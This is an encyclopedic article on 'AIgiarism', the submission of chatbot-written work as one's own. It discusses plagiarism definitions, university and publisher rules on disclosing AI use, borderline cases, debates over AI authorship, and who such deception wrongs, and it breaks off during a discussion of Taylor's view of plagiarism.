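# AIgiarism: Presenting AI Output as One's Own Academic Work

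## Plagiarism before generative AI and the origin of the word AIgiarism

AIgiarism is presenting AI-generated material as one's own academic work without acknowledging the AI's part. Typically, a student asks a chatbot for an essay and submits it under their own name, but a researcher who does the same with a journal article also commits AIgiarism. The word blends "AI" and "plagiarism". It came into use in late 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that could write fluent prose on any subject.

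AIgiarism has few defenders in universities or academic publishing, but people there disagree about what kind of wrong it is. Rules against plagiarism developed to address taking from other people, and a chatbot is not a person. Rules against hiring a ghostwriter seem closer, but they also assume that another person did the writing. Each of these older offences covers only part of the behaviour, and the arguments about AIgiarism make little sense without knowing about them.

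### The older offences

Plagiarism means presenting someone else's words, ideas or results as one's own. It was common long before chatbots. *Plagiarism in research* (Helgesson and Eriksson, 2014) cites studies of particular journals in which up to a third of the published papers contained plagiarism.

Martin's *Automated plagiarism* (2026) sorts plagiarism by what the plagiarist takes. The plainest form is word-for-word plagiarism, such as when a student retypes a paragraph from a book without giving a source. If the student changes enough words to disguise the paragraph but keeps its sequence, it is paraphrasing plagiarism. Plagiarism of ideas may involve no copied wording, such as when a reviewer writes up an unpublished manuscript's finding in new words and stalls the review long enough to publish first.

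In the remaining form, secondary-source plagiarism, a writer finds a paper with a good bibliography and copies its citations into their own article without opening the works cited. This is hard to catch unless one of the copied citations contains a mistake. Martin suspects that it is widespread, and quotes the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who complained in 1976 of bibliographies "wafted in their entirety from one paper to the next". In a related form, bypass plagiarism, the writer also takes the secondary source's content, for example by copying an account of Kant's ethics from a textbook and citing only Kant.

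The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in research with federal health funding, defines plagiarism as the appropriation of "another person's ideas, processes, results, or words without giving appropriate credit". This definition is widely adopted in research. The revised rule in the Federal Register (2024), which applies to allegations that institutions receive from 1 January 2026, keeps that wording. It adds that copying whole sentences or paragraphs is plagiarism when it materially misleads the reader about what the author contributed, but that using stock phrases for a common method or reusing one's own text is not. It also defines "person" broadly enough to include corporations and other legal entities.

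Helgesson and Eriksson define plagiarism as using someone else's "intellectual product", such as a text, an idea or a result, and "thereby implying that it is their own". They started from what existing definitions share, which is that the plagiarist appropriates work and passes it off, and then tested each part. They rejected "stealing" because a colleague can willingly hand over a text and the recipient still plagiarises it by implying authorship. They rejected "passing off" because it suggests intent, and people also plagiarise because they do not know the rules. They also found "work" too loose. If a man admires a chair that a friend designed, builds an identical one and claims the design, the carpentry is his own, but he has plagiarised the idea of making the chair that way.

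ORI's wording describes plagiarism as taking from a person, while Helgesson and Eriksson's describes it as using a product, though one that is still "someone else's". Nobody had to choose between these definitions when only people wrote essays.

Not all unacknowledged use of other people's words attracts blame. Politicians deliver speeches written by their staff, and celebrities publish ghostwritten autobiographies. Martin calls this institutionalised plagiarism, because the setting treats it as routine. He calls the kind that universities punish competitive plagiarism, in which the plagiarist gains credit at another's expense in a setting that condemns it. Universities condemn it partly because they use written work to assess students. In an interview for *The Robots are Here* (Prather, Becker and colleagues, 2023), a report on AI in computing education, the computing educator Michael Kölling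 said that teachers want to assess intellectual achievement, and that "we take the written work as evidence of that". An essay written by somebody else gives teachers false evidence of the student's achievement, even if the writer agreed to the arrangement.

Rules against several other offences also protect that evidence, and none of these offences requires an author to have lost credit. The European Network for Academic Integrity (ENAI) defines them in its glossary. ENAI's *Collusion* (2022) describes undisclosed collaboration on a task that each student should complete alone, as when two friends write one laboratory report and both submit it. ENAI's *Contract cheating* (2022) describes the use of an undeclared or unauthorised third party to help produce work for credit, whether or not the third party is paid. A student whose sister writes the essay as a favour therefore commits the same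 offence as one who buys it from an essay mill.

Unauthorised assistance is help that the rules of a particular task do not allow. Of these offences, it is perhaps the easiest to apply to AI. Prather and colleagues, who use the University of Auckland's label "unauthorised resources", give the example of a calculator. Using one for data analysis is acceptable, but using one in a calculus test that forbids calculators is misconduct, because the test is meant to show that the student can solve the equation alone. It is not plagiarism, because no author has been wronged.

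ORI limits fabrication to making up data or results and recording or reporting them, as when a researcher describes twenty interviews that never took place. The University of British Columbia (UBC) student glossary also includes made-up source material and literature, so a footnote to a nonexistent book counts too. Falsification is altering or leaving out real data so that the record misleads. Institutions do not consistently separate the two terms, and one of the definitions that Prather and colleagues collect classifies invented content as falsification.

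A single essay can involve most of these forms of misconduct. If a student buys an essay that the seller has padded with copied paragraphs and imaginary interviews, a panel could treat it as contract cheating, plagiarism or fabrication. The list of forms has also begun to grow. QQI, Ireland's state agency for quality in higher education, names plagiarism, fabrication and contract cheating among the examples of misconduct in its *Academic Integrity Principles and Lexicon* (2025), and includes a separate entry for unauthorised use of AI.

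### How a language model writes

The program behind a chatbot is a language model, which its developers have trained on an enormous body of text until it is good at estimating what is likely to come next in any piece of writing. The model splits the text so far into words and fragments of words, turns these into numbers, and uses the relations among them to compute a probability for every fragment that might follow. It selects one, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. Producing an essay takes a thousand or more of these steps.

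A language model chooses among plausible continuations at each step, so its output usually matches no existing document. Even if only two continuations were plausible at each step, a passage of a hundred words could come out in 2<sup>100</sup> ways, about 10<sup>30</sup>, and the chance that a given version already exists would be negligible. Two students who type in the same request will normally get different essays. Text-matching software, the universities' main defence against copying, compares a submission with a store of existing documents, so it generally finds no match.

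AI output can sometimes match a source word for word. A short run of words may coincide by chance, and Martin points out that suitable prompts can make a model reproduce a source exactly. He explains this by saying that the models hold complete texts in databases, which is imprecise. Training produces numerical weights, from which some passages can be recovered, especially those repeated often in the training text. Prather and colleagues regard exact reproduction as extremely rare and set it aside, and Martin thinks it unlikely with more advanced models. But verbatim copying is only one form of plagiarism. Martin also cites a 2023 study by Lee and colleagues, which found paraphrases and ideas from the training text in machine-written passages, as well as exact copies. An essay that passes a text-matching check may therefore still draw heavily on the work of particular authors.

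### Who coined the word, and when

Worry about AI-written essays is slightly older than ChatGPT. On 28 November 2022, the Guardian comment piece *Now AI can write students’ essays for them* called the new writing tools "machines optimised for cheating on school and university papers". OpenAI released ChatGPT two days later.

The word AIgiarism is older than both. Its earliest known use is in a tweet that Mike Waters posted 34 days before ChatGPT was released, at 2:10 a.m. Universal Time on 27 October 2022, which was still the evening of the 26th in the Americas. The tweet's address gives the time, because it contains a number that Twitter bases partly on when the tweet was posted. Without its last 22 binary digits, that number is a count of milliseconds from a fixed moment in November 2010.

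Most readers learned the word from Paul Graham, an American venture capitalist with a large following, who did not coin it. He used it in a tweet whose ID number dates it to 12 December 2022, less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Graham thought the rules against AIgiarism should be "roughly similar to those against plagiarism", because a plagiarist claims credit falsely as well as taking it from another person, and the claim is still false when the source is a machine. Press accounts then named Graham as the word's inventor. DesignTAXI's *ChatGPT Says It Has A Fix To Catch Plagiarizers Claiming Its Work*, for instance, credits him with coining it and mentions his marriage to Jessica Livingston, one of OpenAI's backers. Some later writing on education dates Graham's use to 31 January 2023, seven weeks after the tweet, so that date can at best refer to a repeated use.

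Waters therefore used the word more than six weeks before Graham. The dates do not show that Graham had seen the earlier tweet. The pun is obvious enough that both of them could easily have thought of it independently, as could someone earlier whose post nobody has found. The dates do show that the word did not originate with ChatGPT, although ChatGPT brought it an audience.

The word's spelling and meaning varied in print at first. *AI based plagiarism detectors* (2023), an article in the journal *Medical Writing*, presents "Aigiarism" as a new type of plagiarism and also warns about online services that paraphrase copied text. Some educators used the word only for running a published source through paraphrasing software so that a text-matching program would no longer recognise it. This is ordinary paraphrasing plagiarism without the labour, and it has an identifiable victim, which an essay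 composed by a chatbot may not.

Chan (2023), in *Is AI Changing the Rules of Academic Misconduct?*, brought the word, which began as a joke on social media, into education research in June 2023, spelled "AI-giarism". Chan, a professor of education at the University of Hong Kong, presented it as a new term that the academic literature had barely defined, and proposed a definition that covers both unacknowledged AI text and unacknowledged human work reproduced through an AI. Chan surveyed 393 undergraduate and postgraduate students, who rated AI-giarism on a five-point scale. No questionnaire on the subject existed, so Chan wrote one, drawing on research about AI in education, policy documents and discussions in university forums. The survey also included questions about traditional plagiarism, based on a Hong Kong university's existing policy.

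Bor Luen Tang, a biochemist at the National University of Singapore, advocates using the word in research publishing. The title of Tang (2024), *AIgiarism is plagiarism*, states a position Tang had already defended in earlier pieces. By 2025 the term was accepted enough to appear in the title of an article by Muhammad Waqas and colleagues in *Studies in Higher Education*. Not everyone has adopted it. Tang notes that ENAI classifies the prohibited or undeclared use of AI writing tools as "unauthorized content generation", a term that does not mention plagiarism. Martin's "automated plagiarism" refers instead to what the model does with the work of human authors, before any student has submitted anything.

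## What counts as AIgiarism

Chan's 2023 definition of AIgiarism covers both reproducing human work through an AI without credit and presenting AI-composed text as one's own. It includes content plagiarised "either from original human-authored work or directly from AI-generated content", and the fault is failing to acknowledge "the original sources or AI's contribution".

AIgiarism and plagiarism of a human author can occur separately. Suppose a student asks a chatbot why the First World War began, and the answer closely follows one historian's argument. If the student submits it with a note that ChatGPT wrote it, the historian still gets no credit. Another student gives the chatbot three articles, has it write a comparison, cites all three correctly and submits the comparison as their own. This misleads the marker about who made the comparison, which a note about the chatbot would have prevented.

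The "or" in Chan's definition is also ambiguous. If the offence requires leaving out both the sources and the AI, the student who used the historian's argument is not guilty, because of the note about ChatGPT. If leaving out either one is enough, the definition covers two offences with different victims. Chan's questionnaire includes a scenario that involves only one of them, in which a student has AI paraphrase passages from other sources and acknowledges the AI but not the sources.

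Most later descriptions still cover both copying human work with AI and presenting AI-generated work as one's own. The University of Hong Kong's *Exploring AI-giarism and AI Guilt*, a page by Chan's team, describes the use of AI to "replicate or generate content without proper attribution". Gəruslu, Jafarov and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing GenAI-Supported Learning in Software Engineering and Computer Science Education*, start with both acts but then describe only students who present AI-generated material as their own. This narrower use is better because only that act needed a new term. Reproducing a human author's work without credit is plagiarism whatever tool is used, and existing rules already cover it.

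Tang distinguishes cases within this second act by what the writer asks the chatbot to do. Asking for a list of papers on a topic uses it as a search engine, and pasting in a finished draft for language edits uses it as a sophisticated grammar checker. Tang counts neither as plagiarism. AIgiarism begins when the writer supplies a topic and a few specifications, has the chatbot write the manuscript from scratch, and submits it with minor edits or none.

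Many researchers also distinguish editing from drafting, though most are more accepting of AI drafting than Tang is. In a survey of 5,000 researchers by the journal *Nature*, 90% accepted AI editing or translation and 65% accepted AI writing all or part of a paper, according to the World Economic Forum's *Should AI write research papers?* Those who accept AI drafting may still expect authors to declare it.

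Tang's examples, a chatbot editing a draft and a chatbot writing one, are clear because they are so different. If a chatbot supplied an essay's argument but the student wrote every sentence, the case fits neither example.

### Four conditions

A working definition has to handle such cases as well. Work is AIgiarism when all of these hold:

- AI produced a substantial part of the content.
- Someone presents the work under a person's name.
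- The setting treats that name as a claim about who did the work.
- Nobody acknowledges the AI's part.

Researchers disagree about how to define AI cheating, as Kim, Toyama and colleagues (2026) point out in *It's OK Because*, an interview study of twenty US undergraduates. Some define it as submitting the AI's work as one's own, and others as using AI without permission or acknowledgement. The conditions above require both a claim of authorship and a failure to disclose the use of AI. They leave out permission because breaking a ban on AI is a separate wrong.

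Without the word "substantial", the definition would count every spell-checked essay as AIgiarism. It is harder to say how much help is substantial. The University of York reserves its offence of "false authorship" for help so extensive that the student no longer counts as the author. That threshold seems too high for AIgiarism. A student who writes most of a dissertation but has a chatbot write the discussion chapter is arguably still its author, yet the chatbot's part is substantial on any ordinary reading.

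*Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for research articles, offers a more usable test, which is whether a reviewer or reader in the field would reasonably need to know about the AI to understand how the research was done or judge whether it is reliable. The draft rejects a numerical threshold because nobody has an objective way to calculate what proportion of a piece of research AI influenced. It also counts small uses together, so a writer who accepts one suggested sentence in each of sixty paragraphs cannot excuse each one separately. In coursework the relevant reader is the marker, who needs to know whatever would change their judgement of what the student can do.

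Resnik and Hosseini (2025) argue in *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication* that disclosure should be mandatory only when AI use is both intentional and substantial. The four conditions do not include intention, so a student who honestly believes that chatbot text needs no acknowledgement still meets them, just as people can plagiarise without knowing the rules. A panel may well treat that student more leniently.

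Text counts as AIgiarism only if someone puts their name to it. If a lecturer hands out an unsigned paragraph for a seminar to criticise and does not mention that a chatbot wrote it, nobody has taken credit for the paragraph.

What people claim by putting their name to a text depends on the setting. Audiences accept speeches written by a politician's staff but not one written by a lobbyist, as Plagiarism Today's *Why is Ghostwriting not Always Considered Plagiarism?* points out. The politician vouches for the views in the speech but doesn't claim to have written it. Świątczak-Wasilewska (2024), in *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession*, accordingly disputes the charge that speechwriting is inherently deceptive. A student who puts their name on an essay, however, does claim to have done the work. Without the condition about setting, AIgiarism would also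 include a professor having a chatbot draft the list of deadlines in a module handbook.

It can be unclear whether a setting requires people to write what they put their name to, and readers sometimes expect this when the sender does not realise it. Fortune (2026) describes how staff at Vanderbilt University used a chatbot to produce an email about community. Students objected that the senders should have reflected on the subject themselves, and the university apologised and opened an ethics investigation. The email was not academic work, so it falls outside AIgiarism, but the students' complaint was similar to complaints about AIgiarism.

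Dropping the last condition would condemn people who are open about what they did, including a student who submits a chatbot's answer and labels it as one. Hosseini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* that compulsory disclosure of writing help is unnecessary and counterproductive, reversing a position some of them took in 2023. If they are right, silence about AI is often innocent, which is an objection to keeping the condition. The definition already excludes most help with grammar, style and readability, because such help rarely amounts to a substantial part of the content. Their argument is hard to extend to coursework in which a chatbot wrote whole paragraphs, because the marker will give the student credit for those paragraphs.

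### Permission and disclosure

Whether the rules allowed the AI and whether the student mentioned it are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Disclosed | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **Permitted** | A tutor allows chatbot drafts. A student submits one and states which sections the chatbot wrote. No offence. | The same student submits the same essay without the statement. AIgiarism. |
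| **Forbidden** | A tutor bans chatbots. A student has one write two sections and says so on the cover sheet. Unauthorised assistance. | The student has a chatbot write the two sections and says nothing. Unauthorised assistance and AIgiarism. |

ENAI's term "unauthorised content generation" covers AI use that is unpermitted or undisclosed. Some universities distinguish between the two. Edinburgh Napier University's *Generative artificial intelligence tools and your learning* lists "undeclared use" and "declared, but inappropriate use", which means using AI content in place of the thinking or skills being assessed. Under Monash University Malaysia's *Academic integrity* rules, students commit a breach if they fail to acknowledge AI use or if they use AI where the chief examiner has barred it.

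A student who openly breaks a ban deceives nobody. The University of Dundee's *Academic integrity* rules describe a mathematics module that allows spell-checkers and reference managers but bans any tool that suggests sentences, code or solution steps. If a student writes "a chatbot gave me step four" beside a proof, the marker can withhold the marks for that step. The student has still broken a rule that classmates kept, and has avoided the practice that the exercise was for. A student who hides permitted help was free to use the tool, but misleads the marker about who did the work, and the marker awards marks on that basis.

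Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University (XJTLU) in China puts all these acts under one heading, "Academic Offences Involving Artificial Intelligence", but penalises them differently. Its *Academic Integrity Policy* (2025) classes the use of a permitted tool with too little disclosure, and no clear intention to deceive, as poor academic practice, for which a student can lose up to 25% of the maximum mark. Substantial use outside the permitted scope brings a zero for the task and a written warning, even if the student disclosed it. The university can suspend or expel a student on a first offence for work that AI generated entirely, especially against an explicit ban. XJTLU therefore treats exceeding the permitted scope as worse than incomplete disclosure. This ranking is defensible for a university that mainly wants to know whether students can do the work, but a journal might reverse it because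 its readers mainly need an accurate account of the research.

Academic publishers have also begun to separate the question of whether a use of AI is allowed from whether it must be disclosed. *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from the publishers' trade association STM, advises each publisher to decide first which uses to permit, and then which of those authors must declare to editors or in the published article. Undisclosed use seems to be common. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reports that Peking University researchers examined more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI writing tools, although 70% of the journals had clear rules. Only one in forty of the papers suspected of using such tools disclosed it. Some of the rest may have used AI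 only for polishing, which would not be AIgiarism.

Partial disclosure counts as undisclosed use if it hides a substantial part of what the AI did. Kim and colleagues interviewed a student whose instructor allowed AI as long as students attached their prompts. The student attached only the first few, fearing what the instructor would think of 25 screenshots.

### Borderline cases

In each of the following cases, a student submits assessed work under their own name and does not mention the AI. Whether the case counts as AIgiarism therefore depends on whether AI produced a substantial part of the content. Durham University's *Academic Misconduct* guidance for its Common Awards programmes is a useful comparison because it gives a ruling on each kind of use.

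Correcting grammar is not AIgiarism, because the claims, their order and nearly all the words remain the student's. Durham does not ask students to acknowledge it. Language tests are an exception, since the examiner is marking the grammar. But correction can gradually become rewriting. According to the University of Melbourne's *Translation and editing tools*, free tools now offer everything from spelling checks to paraphrasing, changes of tone and translation, so a marker can infer very little from the name of the tool. Durham concedes that there is no clear line between polishing and writing, but says students should consult the rules on generated text if stylistic changes throughout an assignment make it more than 2% longer (20 words in a 1,000-word essay).

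Machine translation is AIgiarism only when submitting work under one's own name implies having written the language as well as the ideas. A student who writes an essay in Portuguese and has a chatbot translate it into English has supplied all the reasoning, which may be all the marker cares about in a physics course. The University of Edinburgh's *Using generative AI in your studies* nevertheless treats machine translation of assessed work as false authorship, because the university teaches and assesses in English. Markers there therefore take the English to be the student's own, so an undisclosed translation is AIgiarism. A machine's answer to a translation exercise is also AIgiarism, and Durham forbids it. Researchers face no such general rule, and STM lets each publisher decide how to treat the translation of manuscripts.

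A student who rewrites an AI's ideas in their own words commits AIgiarism if those ideas form the substance of the argument. Rewording does not change where an idea came from, which is why paraphrasing a book without credit is plagiarism. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees condensed and paraphrased a chatbot's essay sentence by sentence and regarded the result as acceptable, but it was still the chatbot's essay. By contrast, if a chatbot only mentions that tariffs might matter and the student then finds the evidence, tests the claim and builds an argument on it, the substantial work is the student's.

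An AI outline that the student fills in by hand is usually not AIgiarism. A list of headings such as "causes", "course" and "consequences" contributes very little. But if the headings state the thesis and each step in its defence, the chatbot has supplied the argument, and the outline should be judged in the same way as borrowed ideas. Durham University permits outlines and advises students to ask for several, so that they have to use judgement in choosing one. It also requires students to declare them. A student who conceals a trivial outline therefore breaks Durham's rule without committing AIgiarism, because a university can reasonably require students to disclose more than the definition covers.

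Heavily edited AI prose is normally still AIgiarism. Chan suggests that modifying the output "sufficiently" can make it original, which is true in principle, but most editing changes the wording and leaves the claims and structure alone. Durham's rule expressly covers generated text that a student has edited or reworked. Putting the text in the student's own style is not enough either, since a chatbot can imitate that style on request. The work stops being AIgiarism only if the revision replaced the substance, so that little of the chatbot's reasoning, order or phrasing survives. Chan also asks whether it matters that the student thought of the prompt. It should not, unless the prompt already contained the argument, just as a customer who sends an essay mill detailed instructions has not written the essay.

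AI-written code is AIgiarism when the examiner is marking the code, or when the findings depend on it. In a programming assignment, the code is the content being marked. The examiner of a biology dissertation might not mark the script that runs the statistics, but the reader has to rely on it and, under Weaver and colleagues' test, needs to know that an AI wrote it. The student doesn't have to mention a script that renames their photographs. Computing students have less guidance on this than essay writers do. *Silent on Code?* (2026) examined the AI guidance of 27 Canadian polytechnics and research universities and found that twelve mentioned code, mostly as one item in a list of things AI can produce. None had a convention for attributing generated code in its core documents. *Did Alice Do Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier research in which students were unsure whether AI-generated code was legitimate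 in assessments at all. Until conventions exist, a comment in the file listing the functions the AI wrote would meet the acknowledgement condition.

Using a chatbot to tidy a bibliography is not AIgiarism. The student found and chose the works, and the chatbot only rearranged punctuation and dates, as reference managers have done for decades. Durham does not require students to acknowledge this help but warns them to check that the tool has not introduced errors. It does want students to declare when they have asked a chatbot to find the works, though under Tang's distinction this still counts as using the chatbot like a search engine. If the chatbot adds a work that does not exist, the student is responsible for the invented reference, even if they wrote every word of the essay.

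## Whether text from a machine can be plagiarised, and who is wronged

Several students in Nicholas Kreuder's introductory philosophy courses submitted ChatGPT's work as their own, and some of them could not see what was wrong with it. Kreuder (2023), in *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?*, calls the defence open to them "no person, no problem". It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Plagiarism is taking words or ideas from another person without giving credit.
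2. A language model is not a person.
3. So copying a language model's text is not plagiarism.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the text contains no human author's words or ideas. This is often doubtful, since models learn from human writing. But a student can reply that much of what a chatbot writes is too general for any particular person to claim. For such text, the argument depends only on its two premises.

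### Whether plagiarism needs another person

The US Office of Research Integrity's definition supports the first premise, because it refers to "another person's" ideas and words. So does the comparison with theft. One interviewee in the WIRED article *ChatGPT is making universities rethink plagiarism* reasoned that if plagiarism is stealing from a person, "I don't know that we have a person who is being stolen from". The comparison may come partly from the history of the idea, since the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, quoted in the magazine VQR, called plagiarism a "comparatively modern" wrong that had developed along with the sense of property in intellectual work.

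Alice Dailey, who chairs the academic integrity programme at Villanova University, told WIRED that the problem was not entirely new, because students have long copied from websites with no clear author. Scientific American's *End of semester meditations on plagiarism* describes students who copied online FAQs word for word and said they saw no need to cite a page that listed no author. The writer points out that the printed World Book Encyclopedia listed no authors either, yet schoolteachers taught children how to cite it.

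A student who copies the encyclopaedia entry takes somebody's words without knowing whose they are. These examples therefore show that a plagiarist need not know who the victim is, but there may still have to be one. A counterexample would need a text that nobody wrote. Suppose a monkey at a keyboard happens to type a good sonnet, and a student hands it in to a poetry class. People might disagree about whether this is plagiarism, but the teacher would be unlikely to let the mark stand.

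Whether presenting a chatbot's text as one's own counts as plagiarism depends on the definition. Helgesson and Eriksson's definition requires the product to be "someone else's", but other descriptions mention only a source. In *Aspirational Attribution* (2026), the law professor Brian Frye, a critic of plagiarism rules, describes them as requiring writers to attribute whatever they copy "from another source". A chatbot is a source in the ordinary sense. Dailey expects the definition of plagiarism to expand to include "things that produce".

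Kreuder calls the students' defence "deliberately obtuse", because the dishonesty lies in claiming work that one did not do, and a chatbot's work is not the student's. Kreuder is right about the dishonesty, but an act can be dishonest without being plagiarism, as when a student invents an illness to get an extension. The first premise may therefore be true on a strict definition of plagiarism. That would help the student very little, since a university can punish a dishonest claim of authorship as a different offence.

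### Whether a language model can be an author

Hardly anyone claims that a language model is a person, but in 2026 mathematicians began to disagree about whether a model can be an author. If it can, the second premise matters much less, because the student would have taken an author's credit.

In 2023 a law journal published an early and partly joking example of a paper that credited a chatbot as an author. *Should Using an AI Text Generator to Produce Academic Writing Be Plagiarism?* named both Frye and ChatGPT as its authors, and printed Frye's words in bold and ChatGPT's in italics. By 2026, papers credited to AI contained major results. In August, Anthropic (2026) announced that a research version of its model Claude had improved a longstanding bound connected with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers. Claude raised the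 proportion of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic called the paper Claude's, and said that two of its mathematicians had studied and validated it. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic lists Claude as the author of such papers, while OpenAI signs its papers with the company's name.

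OpenAI had a different reason for listing only "OpenAI" as the author of its paper on the Erdős unit distance problem. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected when an earlier post named the company's researchers who prompted the model and checked its proof. He said that the whole company had achieved the result, and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process.

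The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which has more than 4,400 signatories and the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, rejects credit for machines. Its section "Affirm the humanity of authorship" states that credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans". The declaration describes authors as people who both take credit for a discovery and assume responsibility for its correctness. It adds that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result".

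Most academic publishers reach the same conclusion on grounds of responsibility alone. They follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) applies this reasoning to systems that can carry out research independently, and argues that such a system is not an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible for its contribution. The scientists who use it have to oversee it, disclose what it contributed and answer questions about the work.

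Responsibility is a good reason to require a human signature, but it is a weaker guide to who did the work. Journals still name a scientist who dies before publication, though that scientist cannot answer questions about the paper. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has so far declined to endorse the Leiden Declaration, partly because of its clause on authorship. According to Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational really*, Gowers imagines a more autonomous AI that reads the literature and solves problems it finds there, and thinks such an AI should be eligible for authorship. In *Quick clarification on authorship*, Michael Harris, who writes that newsletter and belonged to the group that drafted the declaration, calls the clause "a political statement, and not a strict logical deduction". Harris does not claim that the concept of an author excludes such an AI, so mathematicians have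 to decide whom they want to credit.

Neither position would justify a student in claiming a machine's work. Suppose a graduate student copied Claude's paper on the zeta function and submitted it as a thesis chapter. Gowers might say that the student had taken credit due to Claude. A signatory of the Leiden Declaration would deny that Claude was due any credit, but would not conclude that the student had earned it, because denying authorship to a machine does not make its user the author. The declaration also asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use and to search for the human sources behind a result.

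Authors can also record what an AI did without deciding whether it was an author. The share of math preprints that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution (Abrishami, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, 2026).

### The ownership defence

Another argument for accused students relies on contract law. Gorichanaz (2023), in *Accused*, analysed 49 Reddit discussions that each began with a student describing being accused of using ChatGPT. One participant advised telling the professor "You can't plagiarize what you own" and showing them ChatGPT's terms of use, which assign all rights in the output to the user.

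In the United States, there may be little to own in AI output, because the Copyright Office has long taken the position that material generated by AI is not eligible for copyright. The introduction to Frye's *Apologia Pro Plagio Suo* recounts that in October 2023 Frye tried to register an article assembled from ChatGPT's answers. Frye claimed only the elements a human had added, but the office refused the application because it was on a form for single works and parts of the article came from an AI. If a company has no rights in a text, a contract that assigns all of its rights in that text transfers nothing.

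The defence would fail even if the student owned the copyright. Copyright controls who may reproduce a text, whereas plagiarism concerns what people claim about its origin. Neuroskeptic (2016) illustrates the difference with two cases in *Plagiarism Is Theft*. Someone who posts another writer's work online without permission, under that writer's name, infringes copyright but does not plagiarise. Someone who passes off an old work in the public domain as their own plagiarises but does not infringe copyright. Martin adds that plagiarists sometimes hold the copyright, most blatantly when a supervisor takes credit for a subordinate's work. The defence from Reddit would be no better if that supervisor used it.

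Other Reddit users replied that people can plagiarise themselves. A student who submits last year's history essay for this year's politics course owns every word of it, and many universities would still object. But self-plagiarism may not be plagiarism. Savulescu and Schuklenk (2025), in *Forget Plagiarism*, call it "a contradiction in terms", because nobody can steal their own intellectual content, and the US federal rule on research misconduct also excludes the reuse of one's own text. They still think it reasonable for teachers to forbid recycled essays, since each course should produce new work. They say the fault in republishing old material in journals is misrepresenting it to the editors as original. So even if "self-plagiarism" is a bad name, the example still counts against the ownership defence, because the owner of a text can mislead people about where it came from.

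A paid ghostwriter is a closer comparison. Suppose a student commissions an essay, pays for it and acquires the copyright by contract. The writer is content and wants no credit. Nobody has stolen anything, but the student still commits an offence by submitting the essay. Martin writes that "being paid does not negate being plagiarised", and observes that people sometimes defend ghostwriting because the ghost gets paid, but no one excuses a student's purchase from an essay mill that way.

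Someone who ties plagiarism to theft can answer that buying an essay is contract cheating, not plagiarism, because the ghostwriter agreed to it. That may be the better label, but it doesn't make the essay acceptable, which is what mattered to the student. If the ghostwriter's consent and the student's ownership don't make a bought essay acceptable, then a clause in ChatGPT's terms of use and the lack of a wronged author cannot make a chatbot's essay acceptable either.

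### Whom AIgiarism wrongs

Clay Shirky of New York University says ordinary plagiarism deceives the teacher and wrongs the person whose work the student copies, according to the summary in Academica's *Why treating generative AI as plagiarism is not accepted by students*. Since a chatbot's text often has no single source, students commonly think of copying it as a "victimless crime", but it still deceives the teacher.

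The uncredited author is hard to identify. Tang accepts that a chatbot cannot receive intellectual credit as a human author does, and would not care about losing it. Kreuder mentions Daniel Burkett's argument that no consideration of justice clearly supports withholding credit from AI, but that does not amount to a reason for giving it credit. If AIgiarism deprives any author of credit, it is more plausibly the people whose writing the model was trained on. Kreuder thinks this makes AIgiarism far worse than standard plagiarism, because it has hundreds or thousands of victims instead of a few.

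The examiner is much more clearly wronged. A lecturer who reads a good account of drug interactions under a nursing student's name will conclude that the student understands them. If a chatbot wrote it, the lecturer may pass someone who does not, and patients may later depend on that person. Carleton College's *Plagiarism and Artificial Intelligence* has students ask separately whether using an AI would lead them to take text or ideas that belong to others, and whether it would deceive the instructor about how much intellectual work they had done. A student could truthfully answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

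Unlike examiners, readers of research seldom need to judge the author's ability, and a true result is equally useful whoever found it. But they rely on the author to have followed the reasoning and accepted responsibility for it, and an author who pasted in a chatbot's discussion section may have done neither. Hiring committees also read these papers, but like examiners, they want to find out what the candidate can do.

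AIgiarism also harms people who compete with the person who commits it. If two students want one scholarship and the winner's essay came from a chatbot, the loser has a complaint even if the essay was excellent and took nothing from any author. Savulescu and Schuklenk point out that universities allocate grants, salaries and professional status by judging people's personal contributions to knowledge, so a false claim about one's contribution can divert these from someone else. Gorichanaz cites a 2009 essay by Bouville, who objects that the appeal to fairness treats school as a competition when its purpose is education. This objection has some force when each student is marked against a fixed standard, because a classmate's false mark then takes nothing directly from anyone, but it has very little when students compete for one scholarship.

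Bouville is also unpersuaded that cheating is wrong because it hinders learning, and argues that the underlying problem is a lack of motivation. Lost learning also cannot explain why it is wrong to hide the use of a chatbot, since a student who has one write an essay and openly says so misses as much practice as one who hides it. A student who already knows the material may lose almost nothing, but still deceives the marker by hiding it. Lost learning is still a good reason to forbid chatbots in some assignments, and for students to avoid them where they are allowed.

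### Taylor and Tang on the growth of knowledge

In *Reassessing Academic Plagiarism*, the philosopher James Stacey Taylor (2023) argues that because academic work exists to increase knowledge and further understanding, plagiarism is wrong to the degree that it impedes those ends. Taylor denies that the wrong lies mainly in taking credit from another author.

Taylor therefore concludes that "replication plagiarism", which is quoting or paraphrasing someone's work without attribution, might not be an academic wrong at all. If a biologist copies a correct account of an experiment from the original paper and signs it, readers still learn the correct account.

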